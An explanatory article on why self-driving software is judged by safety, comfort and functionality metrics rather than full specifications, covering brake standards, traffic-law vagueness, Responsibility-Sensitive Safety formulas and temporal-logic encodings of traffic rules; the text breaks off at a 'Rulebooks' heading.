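# Safety, comfort and functionality metrics in place of detailed specifications for self-driving software

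## Driving software, specifications and metrics

A self-driving car uses software, instead of a human driver, to steer, brake and accelerate. Some of these cars already carry paying passengers as robotaxis. Anyone who builds or approves the software has to define what it should do. Engineers usually do this with a specification, a set of requirements for acceptable behaviour that lets a tester judge whether a given behaviour passes or fails.

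Nobody has written a complete specification for driving as a whole, because nobody can list in advance everything a car may meet on a public road. Developers and regulators therefore often define what they want with high-level metrics, such as few crashes, a comfortable ride, and trips that reach their destination without holding up other road users. How well these metrics can replace a specification matters, because a regulator who approves a car on its crash rate also approves many behaviours that nobody wrote down.

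### The driving stack

The driving stack is all the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its classical form as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning supply the raw data, which the software compares with a map to locate the car. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning computes a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If a cyclist ahead drifts to the left, perception detects the cyclist, prediction estimates whether the drift will continue, planning lowers the target speed and control sets the brake pressure.

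Engineers like this modular design because they can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the others. Problems tend to arise where modules connect. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a team may tune its perception module for detection metrics that have little to do with what the planner needs.

In a stack learned end to end, one model turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole model jointly, using errors in the final driving to adjust every layer. Tesla adopted this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in which, Nebot and Berrio Perez report, a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely. The systems in the survey still have internal structure, but they count as end-to-end because developers train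 the parts together around the final driving behaviour.

The software's design affects what engineers can specify. In a modular stack, they can write a requirement for one part, for example that perception must detect a pedestrian at 60 metres in daylight, and test that part alone. A single learned model may have no separate part that such a requirement could apply to, in which case the requirement must cover the behaviour of the whole car.

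An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driving. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes and uses the term for Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of automation. A test car with a safety operator on board still counts. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged, so the supervised version of Tesla's software is not an ADS, however much of the driving it does. According to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, the driving task includes the operational and tactical work of driving in traffic but not strategic decisions, such as where to go.

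An automated driving system normally has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a United Nations regulation then in draft, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the car will meet. An ODD reduces how much has to be specified. A robotaxi that never drives in snow needs no requirements for it, though requirements for an ordinary city street on a weekday morning are still hard to write.

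### How engineers specify a brake

Car makers have long specified software for narrower jobs, such as anti-lock braking systems (ABS). An ABS measures how fast each wheel turns. When hard braking is about to lock a wheel, the system holds, releases and reapplies the brake pressure in quick cycles, so the tyre keeps its grip and the driver can still steer.

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) worked through the specification of such a brake for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. They followed ISO 26262, the industry's standard for hazards caused by electrical and electronic faults. Applying seven guidewords, such as "loss of function" and "more than intended", to each of the brake system's 23 functions, they identified 171 possible malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to at least one of nine hazards for the vehicle. They graded each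 hazard on a scale up to D, based on how severe it would be, how often the car would be in a situation where it mattered, and how well a driver could control it. They then derived eight safety goals for the vehicle from the hazards, and 198 requirements for the system and its parts from the goals, including 91 for the control module and eight for the wheel-speed sensors.

For example, one listed hazard is that the wheels lock and the car no longer responds to steering. The matching safety goal, graded D, is to prevent brake-system failures that lead to this loss of control. One requirement under this goal is an ABS algorithm that determines when a wheel would lock and prevents it. Another requires the system to check that its sensor readings are plausible. If it cannot check them, it must enter a defined safe state within a set time and show the driver an amber warning. In the test, a driver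 brakes hard in a bend at more than 100 km/h with the connections of the left and right wheel-speed sensors swapped. To pass, the system must detect the fault, keep the front wheels from locking, enter the safe state and alert the driver.

Every requirement lists the numbers of the safety goals it serves, so an engineer can trace a failed test up to the hazard behind it, or start from a hazard and find the requirements and tests that address it. Becker and colleagues left many of the time limits "to be determined" because they were describing a generic brake and each manufacturer would have to fill in its own. Even a brake needs some exceptions, but they are few enough to write down. For example, a locked wheel can stop the car sooner on snow or sand, so the requirement permits locking on such surfaces if the software can recognise them.

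The law also specifies brakes, by their results. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, the current US text, a car that brakes from 100 km/h on a test surface of known friction must stop within 70 metres, and no wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second while the car is going faster than 15 km/h. The tester makes six stops, and one within the distance is enough. For a car too slow to reach 100 km/h, the limit is

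S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

where S is the stopping distance in metres and V the test speed in km/h. At V = 100 the formula gives the same 70 metres, and at 80 km/h it gives 46.4. Anyone with a test track and the right instruments can settle whether a car complies. The standard is nonetheless a partial specification, one that covers some situations or properties and is silent on the rest: under its heading for ABS performance stands the single word "Reserved".

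Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what people wanted. Suppose a car stops in 65 metres with no wheel locked, but the ABS shakes the pedal so violently that a startled driver lifts a foot off the brake. The car would pass verification against the 70-metre limit, but validation with ordinary drivers might well reveal the problem. A requirement to prevent it can then be added to the specification, and Becker and colleagues do include one that changes in brake pressure must not confuse the driver into braking unsafely. Driving software depends much more on validation because it has no complete specification to verify against.

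### What a metric is

A metric is a rule that turns observed driving into a number. Stopping distance is a metric, and the 70 metres in the US standard is its acceptance threshold, the value a metric must meet for the system to be acceptable. The numbers people quote for self-driving cars are mostly aggregate metrics, which summarise many trips or combine several measures into one.

Metrics for self-driving software fall into three groups. Safety metrics, such as crashes per million miles, measure harm and the risk of it. Counting crashes requires a rule about what to include. NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It also counts a car as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision, even if the car touched nothing. Comfort metrics measure how the ride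 feels. For example, a developer might count how many times per hundred miles the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared. Functionality metrics, such as the share of trips the car completes without human help, measure how well the system does its job.

Developers use numbers like these well before any regulator sees them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step way of training an end-to-end model. The model first learns to imitate good human drivers, then improves on rare and dangerous situations through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for wider safety margins, smoother driving and less need for human intervention. These rewards roughly correspond to safety, comfort and functionality. Companies apply acceptance thresholds later, when they decide where their cars may go. According to the same paper, Waymo expands its robotaxi service to new areas in stages, using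 quantitative performance thresholds to govern each stage.

### The double-parked van

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a two-way city street with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. A double-parked delivery van blocks the lane ahead. A cyclist riding alongside the robotaxi, on the kerb side, will also have to get round the van. Cars are coming the other way, with gaps between them.

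A requirement for this street might begin with the solid line. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that uses a ranked list of rules, in which "Do not cross solid lane line" ranks second, above the rule for dashed lines. In one of the paper's scenarios, the car can pass a double-parked vehicle without leaving its lane, but the van on this street doesn't leave enough room for that. In another, changing lanes would break a higher-ranking rule than stopping would, so the planner stops the car. A robotaxi with the same priorities would wait behind the van until the van moved.

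*An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) discusses an early example of this difficulty, in which a truck is unloading in a lane with a continuous line beside it. Under traffic law, the driver behind must wait. A human driver may wait for a while, check that the opposite lane is empty, cross the line and come back after passing the truck. A police officer on the spot might even order the driver to do it. A robotic car that keeps strictly to the regulation stays stuck, which could last for hours if the obstacle is a broken-down car.

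A rule against crossing solid lines needs an exception for obstructions such as a stopped van. The specification could let the car cross to pass a stationary obstruction if the opposite lane is clear for a stated distance and any cyclist has at least 1.5 metres of room. It would also have to define how long the van must have stood there before it counts as an obstruction rather than traffic, and what the car should do if the cyclist pulls out first. A brake engineer can look up a stopping distance, but the answers to these questions are not obvious even to experts. For *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), researchers showed experts an automated car behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, no safe passing zone was in view, and the passenger had a meeting to get to. The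 researchers asked what everyone in the scene would do and why.

Metrics contain no instructions about the line or the cyclist, and they produce figures only after the trip. Three robotaxis could handle this street differently. One waits eleven minutes for the van's driver to come back. Another lets the cyclist go ahead, waits for a long gap in the oncoming traffic, then crosses the line and passes the van. The third pulls out at the first gap and passes the cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare. None of them crashes or brakes hard, so they score the same on the safety and comfort measures above. All three also complete the trip without human help. If the developer tracks punctuality too, the robotaxi that waited for the driver scores worst and the one that passed closest to the cyclist scores best. In a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a week, one late arrival changes the weekly punctuality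 figure by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Under the plain rule about the solid line, the robotaxi that waited passes and the other two fail, including the one that most people would call well driven. A metric for the distance between car and cyclist would distinguish the two that fail, but only if someone had thought to measure it beforehand.

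## Why a full specification cannot be written

A developer could repair the rule about the solid line by adding clauses to it. For the street with the double-parked van, the repairs might go like this:

| Clause | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| Never cross a solid line. | The robotaxi waits behind the van until the van's driver comes back. |
| Cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle. | The robotaxi pulls out past a row of cars waiting at a red light. |
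| Cross only if the vehicle has stood still for 60 seconds and there is no traffic light within 100 metres. | The van has stopped so that a passenger in a wheelchair can come down a ramp into the road. |
| Cross only if nobody is on foot near the vehicle and the opposite lane is clear for 80 metres. | At rush hour the gap never comes. A human driver would edge out until somebody let them through. |
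| Edge out if an oncoming driver slows down to give way. | The oncoming driver was slowing down to turn into a side street. |

The clauses also affect one another. Suppose the robotaxi has to drive 30 metres in the opposite lane to get round the van. At 30 km/h this takes 3.6 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres, so the robotaxi needs at least 80 metres of clear road. If another clause makes it follow the cyclist round the van at 12 km/h, the manoeuvre takes 9 seconds, the oncoming car covers 125 metres and the robotaxi needs 155 metres. Anyone who edits the clause about the cyclist must therefore also edit the one about oncoming traffic. A specification with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs that could affect each other in this way.

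None of this proves that the repairs would never end. A brake specification needs exceptions too, and engineers do finish writing them. A useful full specification would give a checkable answer in every situation, and it would be the answer people want. It is easy to cover every situation without meeting both requirements. "Stay parked" covers them all but isn't what people want from a car, and "drive with due care" leaves a tester to decide what due care means for a particular manoeuvre before passing or failing it.

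Five claims support the view that a full specification for driving cannot be written. Cars keep encountering situations that nobody listed, people cannot fully state what they want from a driver, and traffic law leaves much to judgement. The learned parts of the software have no specification of their own, and the car can drive badly even if each part works well. The claims differ in strength, and only some would still apply to a developer with unlimited time and money.

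### An open context

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) describes the public road as an open context. The road has infinitely many features and possible interactions, so nobody can describe it completely, and new features and interactions keep appearing after the car has gone on sale. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a single intersection as its example. An abstract description of the intersection lists the lights, signs, lanes and road users, but one detailed enough for a camera must also include the weather, the lighting, and the colour and texture of everything in view. Even 40 yes-or-no features would allow about a trillion combinations, and at the level of pixels the number is practically infinite.

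A requirement can cover situations it doesn't list. "Leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres" applies to every cyclist on every street, so the large number of possible situations is weak evidence on its own that a full specification cannot be written. The stronger reason is that nobody can foresee every feature that changes what the car should do. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, whose arrival was unforeseen. Many of the datasets used to train perception software do not include it, and software trained on them would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A requirement based on pedestrians moving at walking pace would then be wrong for a rider doing 20 km/h.

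Which features matter also depends on the car. As Poddey and colleagues point out, metal structures may matter for a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant for a car with no heat sensor and no other part that heat could disturb. A regulator therefore can't draw up one list of relevant features for all manufacturers, and a manufacturer that adds a sensor has to recheck its own list.

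### What people meant and what they wrote

Poddey and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of purpose. The intended purpose is what people have explicitly asked for, for instance in a specification. This use of "intended" follows the industry's safety standards. The aimed purpose is what people meant, much of which they have never stated. A passenger who asks for a quick trip to the station does not add that the car should avoid frightening cyclists. People can often say what the car should do when they are shown a particular situation, but they cannot go through every situation beforehand. They therefore state their expectations in general terms, which different engineers interpret differently.

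Engineers turn a product idea into written requirements, the requirements into a design and the design into code. At every step they rely on a simplified model of the world, which rests on assumptions, many of them unstated. If an assumption is false, the step's output may not achieve what its input called for. Poddey and colleagues call this difference the deductive gap. It means a car can behave exactly as specified, pass its verification tests and still drive unsafely. Unlike a worn part, which affects a single car, such a gap affects every car that runs the software.

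The 60-second clause for the van could produce such a gap. An engineer who writes it assumes that traffic never queues for a full minute unless there is a traffic light nearby. The test team shares the assumption, so its scenarios have parked vans that stand for ten minutes and queues that clear in 40 seconds, and the car passes them all. Then the car joins a queue at a level crossing, waits a minute, and drives along the wrong side of the road towards the barrier. Poddey and colleagues call test results like these a misleading argument, and they consider it more harmful than missing evidence because the tests appear to confirm the false assumption. They propose writing the assumptions down and monitoring them while the cars are in service. A monitor that reported every queue longer than a minute might have revealed this mistake before a car reached the level crossing, but only after the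 software was in use on the road.

What people want can also conflict. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its passengers might expect it to stop only if a collision is imminent, whereas pedestrians might expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. If someone wants to cross a few metres away from the markings, it may be reasonable to assume that an adult will wait for the car, but a child might step out believing the car has to stop. Salem and colleagues have developers record each assumption next to the requirement that depends on it, which makes bad assumptions easier to find. An industry standard, ISO 21448, calls for developers to look for shortcomings in the behaviour they specify, but it does not define how they should specify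 it. Where passengers and pedestrians disagree, more careful questioning won't produce the right requirement, so someone has to decide what the car should do.

### Traffic law

Traffic law does not fully settle these choices. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites this as a rule that a machine can't follow without a more explicit version. Under the Code, drivers should also avoid pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car complies depends on what the other driver does, so a specification would also need assumptions about other people's driving, and could be unsafe whenever those assumptions failed.

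Some rules contradict each other. A red light means stop, but in many countries a green arrow allows a driver to turn at a red light if there is enough space. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes using computers to find such conflicts. This one is easy to resolve once found, but others have no written resolution that a programmer could follow. In England, an act of 1835 makes it an offence to drive on the pavement and lists no exceptions. *Automated Vehicles*, a 2018 joint consultation paper by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, discusses a driver who swerves onto an empty pavement to avoid a child who has run into the road. The commissions wrote that no prosecutor would bring a case under the 1835 act, and that a driver who failed to swerve might even be guilty of dangerous or careless driving.

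The Law Commissions asked the public whether an automated car should be able to mount the pavement. According to their summary, 64 of the 124 respondents would allow this if it avoided a collision. The road-safety charity Brake opposed all sudden manoeuvres onto pavements, and Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, argued that swerving would very rarely be the best course in a 30 mph area.

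Programmers can interpret even a speed limit in different ways. The consultation paper describes an American experiment in which someone drove at the speed limit for just over an hour while a computer recorded the speed. The researchers asked 52 programmers to write code that counted the violations in this record, and the totals ranged from 0 to 932. Some programmers had instructions to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Many of the differences came from how much tolerance they allowed and how they separated one offence from the next. British police guidelines also include a tolerance, with a fixed penalty appropriate only from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

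Lawyers use the term "open texture" for words whose application to new cases is unsettled. *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 paper, identifies vagueness and open texture as the main difficulty in turning law into code. The classic example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked how to interpret a rule against vehicles in a park. In the commissions' version, a lawyer defines a vehicle as any wheeled conveyance used to transport a person, and an engineer concludes that pushchairs are illegal. The lawyer disagrees, because a park that wanted to ban pushchairs would have done so explicitly.

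In 2018 the British company FiveAI nevertheless called for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete, machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions. It would include exceptions, such as exactly when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. The commissions replied that such a code might be desirable but would be extremely difficult to produce. Researchers had by then formalised some individual traffic rules, but a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) found that none of the studies it reviewed dealt with vague terms and exceptions together.

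By their final report in 2022, the Law Commissions had concluded that a digital rule book with precise rules for every instance "is not possible". They argued that nobody can predict every future scenario, and that it would be as unrealistic to demand this of developers as of regulators. They recommended a forum in which government and developers would work out how road rules apply to automated driving, an idea that 71 of 75 respondents supported. Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, disagreed about the rule book and offered its mathematical model of safe driving as a basis for one. It also wanted cars to be free to depart from road rules when doing so is safe and avoids a collision, a sensible exception that would need a definition of "safe".

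Lawmakers can still make the law more precise by replacing vague rules with numbers, one rule at a time, for the situations they think of. In December 2021 the UK government laid before Parliament changes to the Highway Code that included minimum distances for overtaking cyclists of 1.5 metres at lower speeds and 2 metres at higher speeds. The older guidance had only advised drivers to give cyclists at least as much room as they would give a car.

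### Learned components

No engineer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers train a neural network on labelled images instead. The resulting detector has no written description of what it should detect. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes this as a major obstacle to applying ISO 26262, the standard used for the brake, to the perception software of self-driving cars. The standard implicitly assumes that engineers have specified every function. The closest thing to a specification for perception is the training set, which gives the right answer only for the images it contains.

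The behaviour people intend, the behaviour the specification describes and the behaviour the software produces can all differ. Engineers can verify a brake's software against its specification, but a learned pedestrian detector has little or no specification, so they have to compare its behaviour directly with what people intend. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) concludes that machine learning only moves the problem, because developers no longer have to derive a suitable specification but have to show that the network learned what people intended.

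That is hard to show one case at a time. In an example from the same paper, a network gives an object in a video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability falls to 26%, with 67% for a road sign. Testers therefore tend to work with rates. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for at least two in the version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed: how often perception misses objects that are there, and how often it reports objects that are not. A limit on missed pedestrians is a metric with an acceptance threshold. It allows a certain share of misses without specifying which pedestrians the car may miss.

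Developers train networks because nobody could write the rules, so the use of learned components is mostly a consequence of the other difficulties. This makes it weaker evidence against a full specification than it may appear. But it also means that a requirement for the whole car depends on parts whose own behaviour nobody has specified.

### Good parts and bad driving

A complex system's behaviour results from the interaction of its parts, which Poddey and colleagues list as another reason why it cannot be described completely. Burton and McDermid (2023) identify this emergent complexity in *Closing the gaps* as a source of uncertainty in judging whether an automated car is safe.

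Suppose a team allows its perception module to misclassify pedestrians in 2% of video frames. The prediction module starts a new track whenever an object's class changes, and the planner ignores tracks shorter than half a second to avoid braking for false detections. All three modules pass their own tests. Then someone in a carnival costume steps into the road, and the perception module misclassifies that person several times a second, even though such errors are rare on average. The planner never receives a track long enough to act on, so the car doesn't brake.

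A game-theory study by Fox and others (2018), quoted in the Law Commissions' consultation paper, argues that if people know an automated car will always stop for anyone in its path, they can take priority over it every time, and it will make little or no progress. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed automated minibuses once every three hours. The study concludes that the car must pose some credible threat, with a probability of collision above zero, although always stopping seems obviously right. It is hard to imagine a regulator writing that threat into a requirement, even though human drivers edge through crowds on busy shopping streets.

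These examples show that a team can't build a full specification by combining specifications of the parts, but they don't rule out writing one for the whole car. Becker and colleagues, for example, started with vehicle-level hazards and worked down to the brake's components.

### What unlimited time and money could buy

Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody could determine the boundary between valid and invalid combinations of purpose, context and car, and that it would be too complicated to handle even if someone could. They imagine an omniscient observer who can sort every combination. If someone wrote out the resulting boundary, validation would turn into verification, because a tester would only have to check each car against it.

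A large enough budget would help with the complexity. Computers can do more every year to work through the trillion combinations at an intersection, the 19,900 pairs of clauses, the interactions between modules and the translation of existing road rules into code. Learned components are a similar problem, since a developer could avoid them by using only parts with written specifications, though a car built that way might detect its surroundings too poorly to be useful.

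Even with an unlimited budget, nobody could specify how a car should treat a kind of road user that has not been invented yet, so a specification that was complete on the day the car went on sale could be incomplete a year later. Money also would not settle what passengers and pedestrians disagree about, and until someone decides, there is no right answer to write down. Much of the vagueness in traffic law comes from undecided questions like these, which lawmakers left for police, prosecutors and courts to judge as cases arise.

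General rules can apply to situations their writers did not foresee. FiveAI told the Law Commissions in its consultation response that a digital code could cap the risk of harming a pedestrian without prescribing how a car should calculate or control it. Such a clause would cover scooters and anything that comes after them. But unlike a stopping distance on a test track, this risk cannot be measured from a single manoeuvre. It has to be estimated, usually from many trips, which makes the requirement a metric. So engineers cannot write a specification in advance that stays complete, checkable and right on ordinary streets for as long as the car is in use.

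### Learner drivers, motorways and language models

States license human drivers without a full specification of driving. An examiner watches a learner for a short while and infers the rest. This is a good objection to requiring a full specification before a car may use the road, but anyone who raises it concedes that nobody has one. The objection also relies on abilities that learners already have. People are good at pursuing partly defined goals, such as driving from York to London, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that they "fill in" the details on the way. Driving lessons, as Abeywickrama and colleagues note, spend much of their time on special cases, and much of the test checks whether the learner interprets the rules as others do. An examiner can assume that someone who recognises a pedestrian now will still recognise the same pedestrian a moment later. A developer has to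 show this for a network whose estimate drops from 83% to 26% between two frames. A developer whose software had learned this kind of background knowledge from human driving could fairly ask for similar treatment, but would need evidence that the software had learned it.

A narrow operational design domain leaves much less to specify, and most of the systems that developers consider deploying depend on one, according to Abeywickrama and colleagues. On a motorway there are normally no cyclists, crossings or oncoming cars, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) formalises a set of rules for dual carriageways. Burton and colleagues describe motorway systems that work only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking, and point out that such restrictions reduce what the car can do. Describing the domain raises the original difficulty again, since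 Abrecht and colleagues hold that the description can only be coarse and approximate. A motorway can still have a mattress in the middle lane or someone walking away from a broken-down car. A full specification may be possible for a shuttle on a closed track. Narrowing the domain helps much less with city robotaxis, which would carry few passengers if they could use only streets without double-parked vans.

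Language models could reduce the work of writing a specification. A developer can ask one for a thousand ways in which the clause about the van might fail, have it draft the exceptions and translate them into formal logic, and then use a solver to search for contradictions. Because the models have learned from a great deal of writing about driving, including people's excuses and complaints, they can also put into words some expectations that no engineer would have thought to record. This weakens any argument that a full specification would take too much work, but it does not settle questions that people have yet to decide. Fifty-two copies of a language model might well agree on the number of speeding offences in that hour of driving, but their agreement would not make the count legally correct.

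A developer who had the same model write both the requirements and the tests would also risk the misleading argument that Poddey and colleagues warn about, because a model that omitted level crossings from the requirements could easily omit them from the tests. The specification's length would be another problem. At five minutes per clause, one person could read 50,000 clauses in a little over two working years, which is feasible for a large company, but those clauses form 1.25 billion pairs, too many to check by hand. A solver can find the pairs that contradict each other, but it cannot find those that are consistent and together make the car do something nobody wants.

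## What detailed rules can still specify

A partial specification can be exact about what it covers, as the US brake standard is about stopping distance. Researchers have tried to specify parts of driving just as precisely. They have written a formula for a safe following distance, translated traffic rules into formal logic, and ranked the rules so that a car that cannot obey all of them breaks the least important one.

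### A formula for following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe driving that their company, Mobileye, has since promoted to regulators. RSS starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It aims for a car that never causes a crash, since no car can avoid every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot escape another car that swerves into it. The model formalises five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

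For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where d is the gap in metres, v_r the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time of the rear car is ρ, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

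The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The formula describes a bad case, in which the front car brakes at the model's maximum rate while the rear car is still speeding up.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s before it responds, then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 43 metres. If the rear car must brake by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the gap to about 24. A lane of five-metre cars would carry about 1,500 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,500 at the shorter one. The formula is the same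 in both cases, so whoever chooses b_min decides how closely cars may follow each other and how hard they may have to brake with passengers on board.

When the gap is shorter than d, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by no more than a until ρ has passed, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. The proof starts with a safe gap, which must become dangerous before the cars can collide. If it does, the proper response restores a safe gap or stops the rear car without a collision, because d already allows for the worst case. The car may set off again only when the gap is safe, and the same argument applies from there, however long the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)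 confirmed this part of the model with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and derived Python code with the same guarantee.

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance between cars, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. On a multi-lane road, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works because RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If it did, the car might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one in front.

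The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. If the front car brakes at 10.5 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 19 metres, and a rear car that was 43 metres behind and did only the minimum RSS requires would hit it at about 25 km/h. The proof also assumes that the car knows its neighbours' positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors in a separate part of their paper. RSS permits any plan within its limits, so a robotaxi that waits eleven minutes behind a double-parked van still complies.

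### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always" and "at some point in the last three seconds". German law requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this rule for motorways. Slightly simplified, their version is

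G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](begins to cut in) ⇒ safe distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", O[0, 3 s] "at some point in the last three seconds", and ⇒ "implies". So the car must always be at a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds.

The three seconds were the researchers' choice. They drew on the traffic code, an international convention and court decisions, restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check, and then wrote it as a formula. They also had to define "safe distance", and their definition resembles the one in RSS but leaves out acceleration during the response time. In their tests they assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. At 20 m/s this gives a gap of 7 metres, about a sixth of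 the 43 metres in the RSS example.

Other vague words need numbers too. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* defines traffic as "dense" if at least eight vehicles are within 20 metres. An overtaking car must be "substantially" faster than the one it passes, and the paper sets the difference at 10 km/h because a German court had used that figure for trucks. The paper also describes a contradiction in the traffic code. Where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let merging cars in one at a time, but on a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, and the code does not make either rule an exception to the other. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, has since formalised rules for intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

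A formula of this kind gives a yes or no. Signal temporal logic, a version that works with measured quantities, also gives a number called robustness, which is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it. Robustness is calculated from the margin at each moment, for example the distance to a cyclist minus the required 1.5 metres. If the rule must "always" hold, robustness is the smallest margin over the whole manoeuvre, and if it must hold "at some point", the largest. A robotaxi that never comes closer to the cyclist than 1.8 metres has a robustness of +0.3 metres, while one that passes at 30 centimetres has −1.2 metres. When two paths both break the rule, a planner can use robustness to choose the one that breaks it by less.

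Standard robustness judges an "always" rule by its worst moment alone, so it ignores how long a violation lasts. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two paths round a broken-down vehicle that stray equally far out of the lane. They have the same robustness, although only one returns to the lane afterwards. The paper's own measure also accounts for duration, and someone has to set a weight for how much a long violation matters compared with a wide one.

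The 52 programmers who counted speeding offences would all have got the same total if they had shared a formula and its parameters. This kind of agreement is the main benefit of temporal logic for a regulator. It does not show that the formula matches the intent of the law or that the recording is accurate. A set of such rules also does not specify what a car should do when it cannot follow them all.

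### How often drivers break formal rules

Human drivers break these rules often. Maierhofer and colleagues applied theirs to several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them on German motorways. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, even though the researchers' parameters allow very short gaps. About 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule tested.

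Other studies found much higher compliance among drivers. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, vehicles followed too closely about 8% of the time at a German merging point and 4% at a Chinese one, although roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined over 14 million data points from Waymo's recordings and found that more than half of drivers kept the distance rule strictly, while most of the others deviated from it slightly. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* translated RSS into signal temporal logic and, with the parameters it used, found few violations in the traffic it examined.

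Part of the disagreement comes from whether violations are counted by vehicle or by time. A driver who is too close for one second out of ten counts fully in the first case but only 10% in the second. The parameters also matter. Some of the worst recorded violations in the Waymo data were perception errors in which two vehicles appeared to overlap.

These figures make it hard to argue that automated cars must comply perfectly because human drivers do. They can also reveal mistakes in translating traffic rules into formulas. If nearly every driver breaks a formal rule, the formula is most likely wrong. Testing on recorded traffic helped correct several definitions in the merging study.

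### Rulebooks

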